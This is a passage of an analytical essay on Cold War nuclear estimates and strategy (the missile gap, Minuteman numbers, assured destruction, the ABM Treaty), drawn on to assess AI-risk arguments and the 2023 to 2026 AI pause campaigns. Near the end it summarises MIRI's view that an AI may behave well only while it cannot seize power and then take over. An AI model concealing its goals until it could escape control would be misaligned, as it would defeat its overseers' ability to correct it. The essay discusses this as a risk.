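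Later in 1959, a panel of missile experts learned that the Soviet Union had carried out 25 tests in all, fewer than the 30 to 40 the panel had expected by that summer. The panel concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace, and the agencies stopped calling it a crash effort, though they still expected a large force. The main estimate, issued in February 1960, counted launchers instead of missiles, since a missile in a warehouse can't be fired. The low projections assumed that one factory was making missiles, and the high ones assumed two.

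Parkinson and Potter set these projections beside the numbers that analysts established later:

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force projection | Agencies' projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The agencies' projection for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Their main mistake, an understandable one, was to infer from repeated tests of the SS-6, the first Soviet intercontinental missile, that the Soviet Union meant to deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was huge and used fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile.

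Each armed service also had an interest in the answer. The Air Force, which would own most of the American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. In August 1960 the agencies could not agree, so their report included three projections of the Soviet programme, with totals of 200, 400 or 700 missiles by mid-1963. It also carried 36 dissenting footnotes.

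By then there was good reason to suspect that the missiles did not exist. A working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find them. The Air Force replied that the agencies were looking in the wrong places. U-2 photographs might have helped settle the matter, but on 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected sites, and the flights over Soviet territory ended.

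Politicians also used the gap for their own purposes. Senators Stuart Symington, Henry Jackson, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy supported Air Force generals who attacked Eisenhower's defence policy. At a hearing in January 1960, Johnson asked why the agencies had changed their "yardstick" for measuring the threat. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on closing the gap.

New evidence about Soviet missiles came from several sources. An American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that a 1961 estimate then put the Soviet force at four missiles.

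The documents show that the estimates fell more slowly. In June 1961 the agencies still estimated 50 to 100 launchers, though the Army and Navy said "a few" and the Air Force said at least 120. By 21 September the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, while the Air Force still estimated about 50 (US State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Analysts settled on four only in retrospect. RussianSpaceWeb counts six launch pads for the missile because it includes two at the test range. By Ellsberg's account, the United States had about 40 operational intercontinental missiles, so by September only the Air Force's figure still put the Soviet Union ahead.

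The September forecast was also much more accurate than the earlier ones. The agencies predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

### A thousand Minuteman missiles

President Kennedy learned in the autumn of 1961 that the gap was a myth, as the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* notes. The United States then built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. The Minuteman was a small, solid-fuel missile that the Air Force kept in underground silos, ready to launch quickly.

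Plans for a large force already existed. *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower*, a briefing given before any American intercontinental missile had entered service, described approved programmes that would provide 180 Atlas and Titan missiles and 144 submarine-launched Polaris missiles by early 1964. *ICBM Force Objectives*, dated 21 February 1958, already contained a higher goal of 600 intercontinental missiles by fiscal year 1964, 400 of them Minutemen.

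In 1961 McNamara had to decide how many Minuteman missiles to recommend buying in fiscal year 1963. A table in his memorandum to the president, published by the National Security Archive, shows that he proposed 100 in silos, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 300 and the Air Force 600. (He and the Air Force agreed on another 50 mobile ones.) He told the president that the extra forces of all kinds that the services wanted would cost about $10 billion over five years and were not worth it. According to Gresham, who writes for a popular military history magazine, the head of the Strategic Air Command wanted an eventual force of some 10,000 Minutemen, ten times the number built.

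So the final figure was far below the Air Force's largest ambitions but still far more than four Soviet missiles could justify. The formula for sizing a deterrent force shows how much the discovery should have mattered. In the earlier example, a country that expected to keep only a tenth of its weapons after an attack needed 2,000. If the enemy has almost nothing to strike with, nearly the whole force survives, and 200 are enough. Bombers and submarines complicate the calculation, but they don't remove a difference of that size.

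McNamara had one respectable reason not to cut that deeply. A missile ordered in 1961 would spend most of its service life facing the Soviet force of the late 1960s, and in the same September estimate that ended belief in the gap, the agencies repeated their view that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. Ellsberg thought the discovery should have prompted a complete reassessment of the American build-up. He recalled that nobody he knew considered one "for a moment", and that for some time most of his RAND colleagues went on studying bomber vulnerability much as before.

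### How much of this did the strategists cause?

The historian Henry Snow gives the harshest verdict in *Nuclear Rationality* (2025), blaming a circle around Wohlstetter for having "terrified the nation with the claim of a 'missile gap'". Most of the evidence points instead to the intelligence agencies that produced the inflated numbers, the Air Force, which pushed them higher, and the senators who publicized them. According to Ellsberg, Wohlstetter disliked the phrase "missile gap" and preferred "deterrent gap", because his studies also covered attacks by bombers and submarines and did not depend on a Soviet lead in missiles.

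The strategists also did not cause the United States to develop intercontinental missiles. Its first Atlas launch, which failed, was in June 1957, before the Soviet test that started the alarm. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, has suggested that experts at RAND and elsewhere brought American missiles forward by about five years. That seems too much, since the United States was already testing one before the alarm began. The experts' alarm could more plausibly have affected how many missiles the country bought and how fast.

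The strategists' reasoning did help to give the missile count its meaning. If ten surviving bombers are enough to deter an attack, it hardly matters whether the Soviet Union has 40 missiles or 400. The number becomes frightening only when someone explains that a sudden strike could destroy the bombers on the ground. RAND had made this question familiar, and the Air Force's answer to it was alarming. By 1960 the intelligence agencies were using the same test. The US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from that year gives the date by which each possible Soviet programme could wreck most of the American bomber bases in a first salvo, which was about the middle of 1961 for the largest programme.

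In practice, protecting a force is also hard to separate from enlarging it. In *Nuclear Heuristics*, Zarate and Sokolski (2009) credit Wohlstetter and his colleagues with introducing the idea of basing missiles in hardened silos. If the silos are far enough apart, an attacker needs at least one accurate warhead for each, so every additional silo makes the rest a little safer. Wohlstetter rejected relying on numbers to keep unprotected bombers safe, but a thousand dispersed Minuteman missiles were both protected and numerous. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) started from the likely case that both sides would have large numbers of hardened missiles, and asked what American forces should be for in that case.

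The Soviet missiles that did exist supported the central point of his advice. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The missiles could not reach Nebraska, but they could reach many of the overseas bases from which he had wanted to withdraw the bombers.

The services and Congress would have wanted a large missile force in any case, which fits Kuklick's view that theories often served decisions officials had made for other reasons. Without the strategists, the Air Force might have bought a similar number of missiles and protected them less well, which would have been more dangerous in a crisis. But the Air Force might also have had more trouble persuading Congress to pay for them, and the surviving evidence doesn't show which effect was larger.

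### Belfield's warning about an "AGI gap"

Belfield drew the comparison with AI in 2022, in an essay for people who worry about catastrophic risks. He relied heavily on Ellsberg's memories of RAND. Ellsberg arrived there in the summer of 1958 and worked 70-hour weeks reading secret studies. He and a young colleague, Alain Enthoven, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. When Ellsberg timidly offered an opinion at an early meeting, Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong," and Ellsberg felt he belonged there. He and his colleagues believed they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or the president.

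Belfield thought people in AI risk circles would recognise this life: the urgency, the blunt arguments, the good salaries, the shortage of women and the conviction that a small group was working to save the world. Some had told him they saw no point in saving for a pension. He admired the atomic scientists and thought they were arguably right to begin, given what they knew. But he argued that clever, sincere people had twice convinced themselves they were in a race that wasn't happening, and that his readers, who were no cleverer than Einstein or Fermi, could make the same mistake.

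He feared that such people might come to believe in an "AGI gap", in which a dangerous opponent had some real chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of building AGI first. After years of warning against a race, they would then join one. He imagined a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would have cost about $84 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of American national income, and thought fear of China was the most likely motive. If China turned out not to be racing, the project would mainly speed up the arrival of a technology that nobody yet knew how to make safe.

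He advised getting good evidence of a rival's programme before starting one, for instance by tracking computing hardware and noticing when leading researchers stop publishing. He also warned against secrecy. The officials who silenced Rotblat kept a useful fact from his colleagues, and the government classified the estimates that ended the missile gap so highly that few people could learn from them. He reminded scientists that a crash programme needs their consent because it can't succeed without their work.

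One good objection to the comparison is that one would expect long hours and unclaimed pensions from people facing a real emergency as well as from people imagining one. The resemblance shows that a sense of mission is poor evidence of being right, but it can't show that the people who have it are wrong.

Belfield also chose cases in which the rival was weaker than Americans believed. He mentions another, the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of a long-range bomber, but only 93 were ever built. He acknowledges that Americans also underestimated rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb. It tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and a government that had waited for certainty about the programme would have learned of it from that test.

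A government may also have to decide without certainty. Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that the agencies had no definitive proof that Siberia was empty of missiles until a satellite flight in late 1961. But they could have given more weight to what they had failed to find. The absence of workers that Inlow noted was evidence, and it was available more than a year before the photographs.

The most serious objection is that the Soviet Union did eventually build the missiles. In October 1963 the agencies counted 105 to 120 operational launchers, and in the US State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) they predicted 400 to 700 by mid-1969. By October 1972 there were about 1,527, according to an American estimate republished by The Black Vault. That was one and a half times the size of the Minuteman force. Someone who defended the build-up in 1961 could say that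 the strategists were right about the danger, though they expected it several years too early.

Whether this rescues them depends on why the Soviet Union built so many. If it was reacting to a thousand Minuteman missiles, the Americans helped create the threat they had imagined. Belfield leans towards this view, and in September 1961 the agencies expected the growing number of American silos to influence Soviet goals. Wohlstetter spent part of his later career arguing that the Soviet Union set its weapons policy for its own reasons, and Michael Howard, in a passage that Zarate and Sokolski quote, thought Wohlstetter had demolished the opposing case. The timing fits both explanations. The Soviet Union was already working on better missiles before the Minutemen were in their silos, but it decided how many to deploy while watching the American force grow.

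Ellsberg had gone to RAND to prevent a nuclear war. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had worked conscientiously on the wrong problem and, "unintentionally, yet inexcusably", had made the world less safe.

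## Assured destruction and the ABM Treaty: nuclear strategy used to limit weapons

The Air Force kept asking McNamara for more missiles and bombers. William Kaufmann, a RAND analyst who advised him, recalls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* that McNamara kept asking, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" His staff's answer was assured destruction, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and then destroy a fixed share of the attacker's people and industry. Officials treated a force that could do this as big enough and used the idea to turn down requests for more weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nuclear strategy only justified building them.

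### How much damage was enough

The required share changed from year to year. In November 1963 McNamara wanted to be able to kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. In December 1964, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he told President Johnson that 25 percent of the people and more than two-thirds of industry seemed a reasonable assumption, though nobody could give a precise figure. The Pentagon later used 20 to 25 percent of the people and half of industry.

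A ceiling on the number of warheads was possible because the targets were cities. Leitenberg (2026) points out that cities can't move, so without missile defences it is fairly easy to work out how many warheads would destroy them. Counterforce planners, who target the enemy's nuclear forces, have no such limit because the enemy can build more. The 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* lists 200 urban and industrial targets for 1965 and the same 200 for 1967, while the projected number of hardened Soviet missile sites rises from 200–500 to 400–1,100.

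The best-known damage figures come from *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) by Alain Enthoven, Ellsberg's colleague at RAND, and K. Wayne Smith. Both had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, they calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. With 200 warheads, the figures rose to 21 percent of the population and 72 percent of industry. The second hundred raised deaths by only 6 percentage points and industrial destruction by 13, and further warheads added still less.

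The gains shrink because the first warheads go to the biggest cities. McNamara estimated in 1961 that the 170 largest Soviet cities held about 80 percent of the country's industrial floor space but only about 50 million of its 210 million people. Once those cities were destroyed, little industry would be left to hit, and the remaining people would be scattered over a very large country.

The death tolls are probably too low. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) found in *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals* that the Pentagon's calculations seemed to leave out radioactive fallout and the effects of economic collapse. Because the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy, they compared weapons by "equivalent megatons", the yield in megatons raised to the power of two-thirds. A 100-kiloton warhead counts as about 0.2 equivalent megatons, so five of them do roughly as much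 damage as a one-megaton warhead while releasing half the energy. About 50 equivalent megatons would destroy half the urban area of the Soviet Union by blast and fire. If that is right, the Pentagon could have set its ceiling much lower.

### Saying no to the Air Force

McNamara was already arguing from diminishing returns in 1961, when he proposed 900 fixed Minuteman missiles by 1967 and the Air Force wanted 2,300. His staff calculated what his preferred force and the Air Force's could each destroy after a Soviet attack. The two did equally well against cities, destroying 79 percent of urban industry in the middle case. The Air Force's larger arsenal did better against Soviet forces, destroying 25 percent of hardened missile sites in the middle case, compared with 7 percent for McNamara's. In the worst case, it destroyed 97 percent of the unprotected sites, compared with 43 percent. McNamara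 told Kennedy that the extra forces yielded "very little" extra destruction, but this was true only of cities.

By 1963 cities had become the official test, and the case for stopping was easier to make. Gordon, in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, used McNamara's own figures against him. Kermit Gordon was the budget director, and he wanted to slow the Minuteman programme. The figures gave the damage that all American forces could do in 1969, with different numbers of Minutemen:

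| Minutemen | Deaths, expected case | Industry, expected case | Deaths, pessimistic case | Industry, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |
| 1,400 | 72% | 90% | 33% | 54% |

The goal was to be able to destroy 30 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industrial capacity. In expected conditions, bombers, submarines and other missiles could meet it without any Minuteman missiles. Even in the pessimistic case, increasing the Minuteman force from 1,000 to 1,400 would have added only three percentage points to the expected destruction of either population or industry.

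*Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963* (Keeny, 1963) reported that McNamara had already cut the goal for 1969 from 1,300 Minutemen to 1,200 but refused to go as far as the budget officials wanted. One argument Gordon listed against his own plan was that Congress and the public might not accept a military budget with no further build-up in strategic forces, so the missiles between 950 and 1,200 were partly a concession to political pressure.

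Later the same analysis led to a cut of 200 more. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, Rusk noted McNamara's conclusion that the country could do without them, since they exceeded what assured destruction required. The force stopped at 1,000, the smallest number in Gordon's table that meets the goal even when everything goes badly.

That match may mean that McNamara's staff derived the number from the criterion, or that they chose a criterion to suit a number they could defend. The Department of State's *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum* (1963), an internal critique from August of that year, gives grounds to suspect the second. It compared three years of budget arguments. McNamara justified the missile force by counterforce in 1961, by limiting damage to the United States in 1962, and by assured destruction in 1963. The planned totals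 of land- and submarine-based missiles for those years were 1,987, 2,163 and 1,972. The Office of the Historian prints the critique with a covering note whose writer thought the numbers might be the fewest the services would accept. He expected Enthoven to answer by changing the rationale and keeping the figures.

The critique also attacked the pessimistic case, which the government was paying for hundreds of missiles to insure against. That case combined six unfavourable assumptions. Even if each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all six being true together was only 1 in 64 (½ multiplied by itself six times).

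Much of this fits Kuklick's view of strategic theories as explanations, but here the explanation helped McNamara refuse weapons. He needed reasons that would hold up against generals who wanted twice as many missiles, and assured destruction gave him a number to defend. The cut from 1,200 to 1,000 missiles is the clearest sign that the theory affected a decision, though the cut was small compared with the size of the force.

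### The weapon worth giving up

Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin extended the reasoning about stable deterrence in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control broadly, as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and cheaper to prepare for. If both sides are safer when neither can disarm the other, an American strategist could welcome Soviet submarines that were hard to find. The same strategist could oppose some reductions, since a country with ten missiles is easier to disarm than one with a thousand.

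This reasoning counted against anti-ballistic missiles, or ABMs, which shoot down incoming warheads. In the earlier example of sizing a deterrent force, a country needed 400 weapons if half survived an attack and half of those got through. If American defences let through only a quarter of the surviving weapons, Soviet planners would need 800. They would also have to build enough to overcome the defence they feared, and if the actual defence worked less well than that, a war would kill more Americans than if the United States had never built it.

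Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. A system too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike, which would give each side more reason to shoot first.

In 1964 McNamara told Johnson that if the United States tried to protect 80 percent or more of its people, the Soviet Union could offset the effort with extra missiles for substantially less money. Enthoven's office found that a nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people whether the country defended 52 cities, 25 or none. The Joint Chiefs were not persuaded, and *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966) lists missile defence first among the issues still dividing them from McNamara in December. McNamara made his argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967, and the National Security Archive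 (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

Three months later McNamara explained the arms race to editors in San Francisco as a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", according to the Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He argued that if the United States built a heavy missile defence, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to defeat it. In the *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967) said that 400 warheads would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and that the American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200.

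In the same speech he announced that the United States would build a "thin" ABM system, costing about $5 billion, to defend against a possible Chinese attack. He warned of a "mad momentum" in the development of all new nuclear weapons and, according to the editorial *The Wrong Race* (1967), predicted pressure to turn this system into a heavy one aimed at the Soviet Union. The New York Review of Books called the decision a surrender to Johnson. A RAND expert quoted in Time's *The Missing Card* welcomed it, saying "We were missing a card. This is it," because no defence could be perfect but this one would be useful in negotiations.

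In 1969 President Nixon renamed the American missile defense system Safeguard and made protecting missile silos its first purpose, according to the Department of Defense. This was compatible with stable deterrence, since defending its silos helps a country to strike back. Wohlstetter and Paul Nitze, a veteran Pentagon official, campaigned for Safeguard for this reason. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two small defensive sites. An accompanying interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

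The treaty closely matches the theory, since two enemies agreed to leave their own cities open to attack. But the theory may not have been the main cause. Safeguard had survived in the Senate in 1969 only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so American negotiators were trading away a system that Congress might have refused to finish.

Brendan Rittenhouse Green, a political scientist whose history of the 1970s draws on declassified records, goes further and finds that American leaders never believed in a permanent nuclear stalemate, according to Mahnken's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*. Scott Sagan, another reviewer there, adds that they used arms control to limit numbers because they feared the Soviet Union would win a race in numbers, but left technology unrestricted because they expected to win that race themselves. On this account, they signed the ABM Treaty without accepting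 the strategists' reasons for it. The treaty still limited a weapon, and the strategists had given officials in both countries an argument they could use in public for limiting defences.

### More warheads under the same ceiling

Other experts thought much less was enough. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* records that Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, calculated that destroying the Soviet Union would take 232 warheads. General Maxwell Taylor asked for "a few hundred" missiles. McNamara's 1964 figure was 400 equivalent megatons. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought such calculations belonged to an unreal world. In a passage that Feiveson and colleagues quote, he wrote that real leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as "a catastrophic blunder".

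The actual force far exceeded even McNamara's figure. In early 1967 he told senators that the United States could kill at least 120 million Russians in retaliation (NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Nuclear Power*), about half the population and at least twice what his criterion required. He defended the excess by saying that planners must assume the worst plausible case.

That rule also led to new weapons. In the 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara kept the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles but proposed fitting 400 of them with multiple warheads that could strike different targets, known as MIRVs. He wanted the same for the missiles on 31 submarines. He reasoned that the Soviet Union might build a very large missile defence, and that many warheads would overwhelm it. He admitted that the Soviet Union had shown no sign of developing MIRVs itself.

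So assured destruction justified the most important nuclear build-up of the following decade, at least on paper. The ABM Treaty removed the danger of a large Soviet defence, but the number of warheads, which the interim agreement did not cover, kept growing. Castillo (2021) notes in *The Cold Comfort of Mutually Assured Destruction* that the Nixon administration signed the agreement knowing that the United States was ahead in MIRVs. The Soviet Union later put MIRVs on its own, heavier missiles, and American officials began to worry that they had made a bad bargain. By 1985 the United States had 1,023 land-based intercontinental missiles, about as many as in 1967, carrying 2,126 warheads. Its submarines carried another 5,728.

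Limits on one thing often push competition towards another, and the strategists could have foreseen this more clearly. They had counted launchers because satellite images showed them.

### Reasons for fighting a nuclear war

Assured destruction has an awkward gap in its logic. Amadae describes it roughly as follows:

1. The threat to destroy Soviet cities is supposed to prevent an attack.
2. If the Soviet Union attacks anyway, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would only kill millions of people.
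3. A rational president might therefore not retaliate.
4. Soviet leaders may know this, in which case the threat won't deter them.

Schelling accepted the paradox and relied on both sides having secure forces. Other strategists wanted threats that a president would have some reason to carry out, such as limited strikes on military targets that spared cities but kept them under threat. James Schlesinger, a former RAND strategist, made this approach official policy as secretary of defense through National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which Nixon signed on 17 January 1974. Amadae argues that orthodox game theory leads to this position. If she is right, the theory Schelling used to defend restraint supports his opponents' position better than his own.

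Schlesinger told senators that a limited strike might kill hundreds of thousands of civilians instead of tens or hundreds of millions. According to Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War*, several of them doubted this, and he returned with a computer estimate of about 800,000 deaths from a one-megaton explosion at each of 1,054 American missile silos. The estimate depended mostly on the favourable assumption that there would be extensive civil defences and that people would use them. Philip Green had found the same kind of abstract reasoning in Kahn.

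President Carter came to office hoping to reduce nuclear weapons, but in 1980 he signed Presidential Directive 59, which made it American policy to be ready to fight and prevail in a nuclear war lasting weeks or months. Nitze had long argued for much the same policy. He thought only the ability to defeat Soviet forces would deter Moscow, and according to *Preponderance Lost*, he would accept arms limits only if they guaranteed American superiority.

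Given the military's response, critics should be cautious about how much influence they attribute to these theories. American war plans had included most Soviet military targets since 1962, even while assured destruction was the public doctrine. After 1974 the Strategic Air Command was supposed to spare cities in a limited strike, but its planners defined "city" so narrowly that a strike would have destroyed them anyway. According to Sagan, civilian officials discovered this only in the 1980s. When the Carter administration promoted its new strategy, the Joint Chiefs complained that they lacked the forces for "these even more elaborate civilian fantasies". This complaint about the theory was also an argument for buying those forces.

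### Wohlstetter's case against the spiral

In 1974 Wohlstetter attacked the idea behind McNamara's San Francisco speech. In two *Foreign Policy* articles, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" and "Rivals, But No 'Race'", he argued that American officials in the 1960s had usually predicted too few Soviet missiles. People remembered the missile gap and assumed instead that the Pentagon always exaggerated. He also pointed out that American spending on strategic forces had fallen. In terms of Richardson's model, he was saying the United States reacted only weakly to its rival.

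McNamara's papers support him on the forecasts. In 1966 he expected the Soviet Union to have between 660 and 1,000 intercontinental missiles in 1971, well short of the roughly 1,500 it had by late 1972. He expected the number of American land-based missiles to stay at around 1,050 and the number of bombers and tankers to fall.

But the same memorandum contains evidence for action and reaction. McNamara thought the Soviet Union was putting its new missiles in dispersed silos because it feared an American first strike, and he wanted MIRVs because he feared a Soviet defence. Each side responded to the other by changing the kind of weapon it built, which a count of launchers does not show. Wohlstetter was right that a simple spiral in numbers does not describe the United States after the mid-1960s, but he did not show that the two countries ignored each other.

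His argument is also uncomfortable for both sides of the dispute about strategists. If the Soviet Union built missiles for its own reasons, RAND's alarms did less harm than critics feared. But in that case McNamara's restraint also did little to restrain the Soviets, a point that anyone who wanted a larger American force in the 1970s could make.

### Which strategists, which weapons, which years

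Enthoven's reasoning about the Minuteman between 1963 and 1967, like Schelling and Halperin's about missile defence, favoured limits on weapons, and officials used it to set some. The claim that nuclear strategy justified weapons fits Schlesinger and Nitze's work on counterforce in the 1970s much better, although their theories often gave a rationale for targets that the Air Force had chosen long before.

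MIRVs are the hardest case for the strategists' defenders, because the argument for them in 1966 was based on assured destruction itself. The theory limited how much damage US forces had to be able to inflict, but not how pessimistic planners could be about Soviet defences. Anyone who could imagine a better Soviet defence could ask for more warheads to inflict the same damage.

The complaint about legitimacy also holds. A public debate over whether the country needed 950 Minutemen or 1,200 made a force that could kill half the Soviet population look like the moderate choice. The debate left no room for supporters of disarmament and little for Burke's 232 warheads. The first premise of the defence of AI risk reasoning is therefore only partly true. Some nuclear strategists asked for restraint and got a little, during a build-up that their own assumptions helped to excuse.

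## The campaigns to pause or stop AI, 2023 to 2026

Most public appeals to slow or stop AI date from 2023 or later. Before that, people who expected AI to cause a catastrophe usually did not argue for slowing it down. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts recalled that people around her had spent about fifteen years hoping to design a superintelligence good enough to prevent a bad one. When that began to look too hard, they still dismissed the idea of slowing AI down, though most thought it wrong to speed it up. Grace acknowledged that she saw only part of a large community.

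Someone who fears superintelligence can decide that careful people should build it first, so the fear does not by itself lead to a halt.

### From an unsolved problem to a long halt

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues for waiting in five steps. Shortened from MIRI's *The Problem*, they are:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level, so human-level AI would soon lead to superintelligence.
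2. A superintelligence would pursue goals persistently, because long and difficult tasks require it.
3. Developers do not know how to give it the goals they intend.
4. With the wrong goals, it would treat people as obstacles or use up what they need to live, and nobody could stop it.
5. So nobody should build one until researchers know how to align it, and only a worldwide ban can ensure that.

The third step depends on how developers make these systems. They run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers afterwards. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which gave people a taste for sugar and fat that served them well before junk food existed. OpenAI conceded much of the point in July 2023, when it wrote that current alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence".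 It announced a team to find better techniques and disbanded the team ten months later.

MIRI calls for delay, rather than just more research, because it thinks nobody can solve alignment by trial and error. An AI that has no chance of seizing power may behave well for that reason, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do with a real chance. Researchers would learn that only once the AI had such a chance, and if it then seized power, they might not be able to try again. MIRI also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would help, since few people could tell a sound solution from a fatal one. It thinks the work could take several generations of researchers, and its leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not act aggressively and soon.

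Many researchers who worry about extinction disagree with the third step. They think alignment methods may improve along with the models, perhaps with the models' help. MIRI replies that using an unaligned AI to do alignment research is dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, because doing so would lead to its own destruction. They concede that a reckless state might take the risk if AI offered a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Their proposal therefore depends on leaders believing that the odds are far worse.

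In 2022, Yudkowsky had seemed to rule out a halt. In a passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that restraint by the powerful "just delays this time limit", because computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He allowed one exception, a complete worldwide stop to progress in both hardware and software, which is roughly what he now wants governments to agree to.

### An arms race that might kill both sides

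Grace used simple games to explore whether a country should race to build AI if AI has a substantial chance of destroying everyone. She did not assume that disaster was nearly certain.

Two countries each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit, and a country that builds alone takes ten units from the other. So far this is an ordinary arms race, in which building pays whatever the rival does. Grace then adds a 50 percent chance that any building destroys everyone, which costs each country ten units. The expected results for one country are:

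| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country refrains | 0 | −10 |
| Country builds | −1 | −6 |

Each country now does best by copying the other, so both governments can hold back if they trust each other and will build if they don't.

The result depends on the probability of extinction, p. If the rival refrains, building is worth 9 − 20p, so building is better only when p is below 45 percent. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10p and refraining is worth −10, so building is better whenever p is below 90 percent.

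Grace stresses that her numbers are made up, and extinction is much worse than losing an arms race. If it is ten times worse, a country whose rival is not building should build only if p is below about 8 percent. But if the rival is already building, the threshold stays at 90 percent, because a country that holds back faces the same risk of extinction and may also lose the race. A warning of extinction can therefore be enough to keep a government from starting a race but not enough to make it leave one.

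This assumes that a second builder adds no danger. Grace drops that assumption in her other model, where each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts no effort into safety. A country that puts all its effort into safety gives up its 50 percent chance of winning. But half of its safety work also benefits the rival, and in the model this is worth more than winning with an unsafe system. Grace admits that the models "probably aren't very good", but they do show that the existence of a rival is not enough to justify racing.

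She also gives historical examples of people holding back valuable technologies, including human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. In another of her examples, Leo Szilard helped arrange for physicists to withhold nuclear research that might help Germany.

The examples are of mixed value. Cloning gives a government little advantage over its enemies. Szilard wanted to slow Germany down while asking his own side to work faster, so he is a better precedent for export controls than for a pause.

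### What people signed

The first large public appeal was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found. The letter, published in March 2023, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent audits. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

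The letter gathered 31,810 signatures. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the first 1,100 or so signatories. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, later that year. He has since suggested that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. A country in Grace's game reasons the same way when its rival is already building.

The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* two months after the letter. The statement held that reducing the risk of extinction "should be a global priority", which people who disagreed about much else could accept, but it did not call for a pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it and continued building AI. The organisers succeeded in making it widely known that many experts took the danger seriously, but the signatures are not evidence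 that those experts supported restraint.

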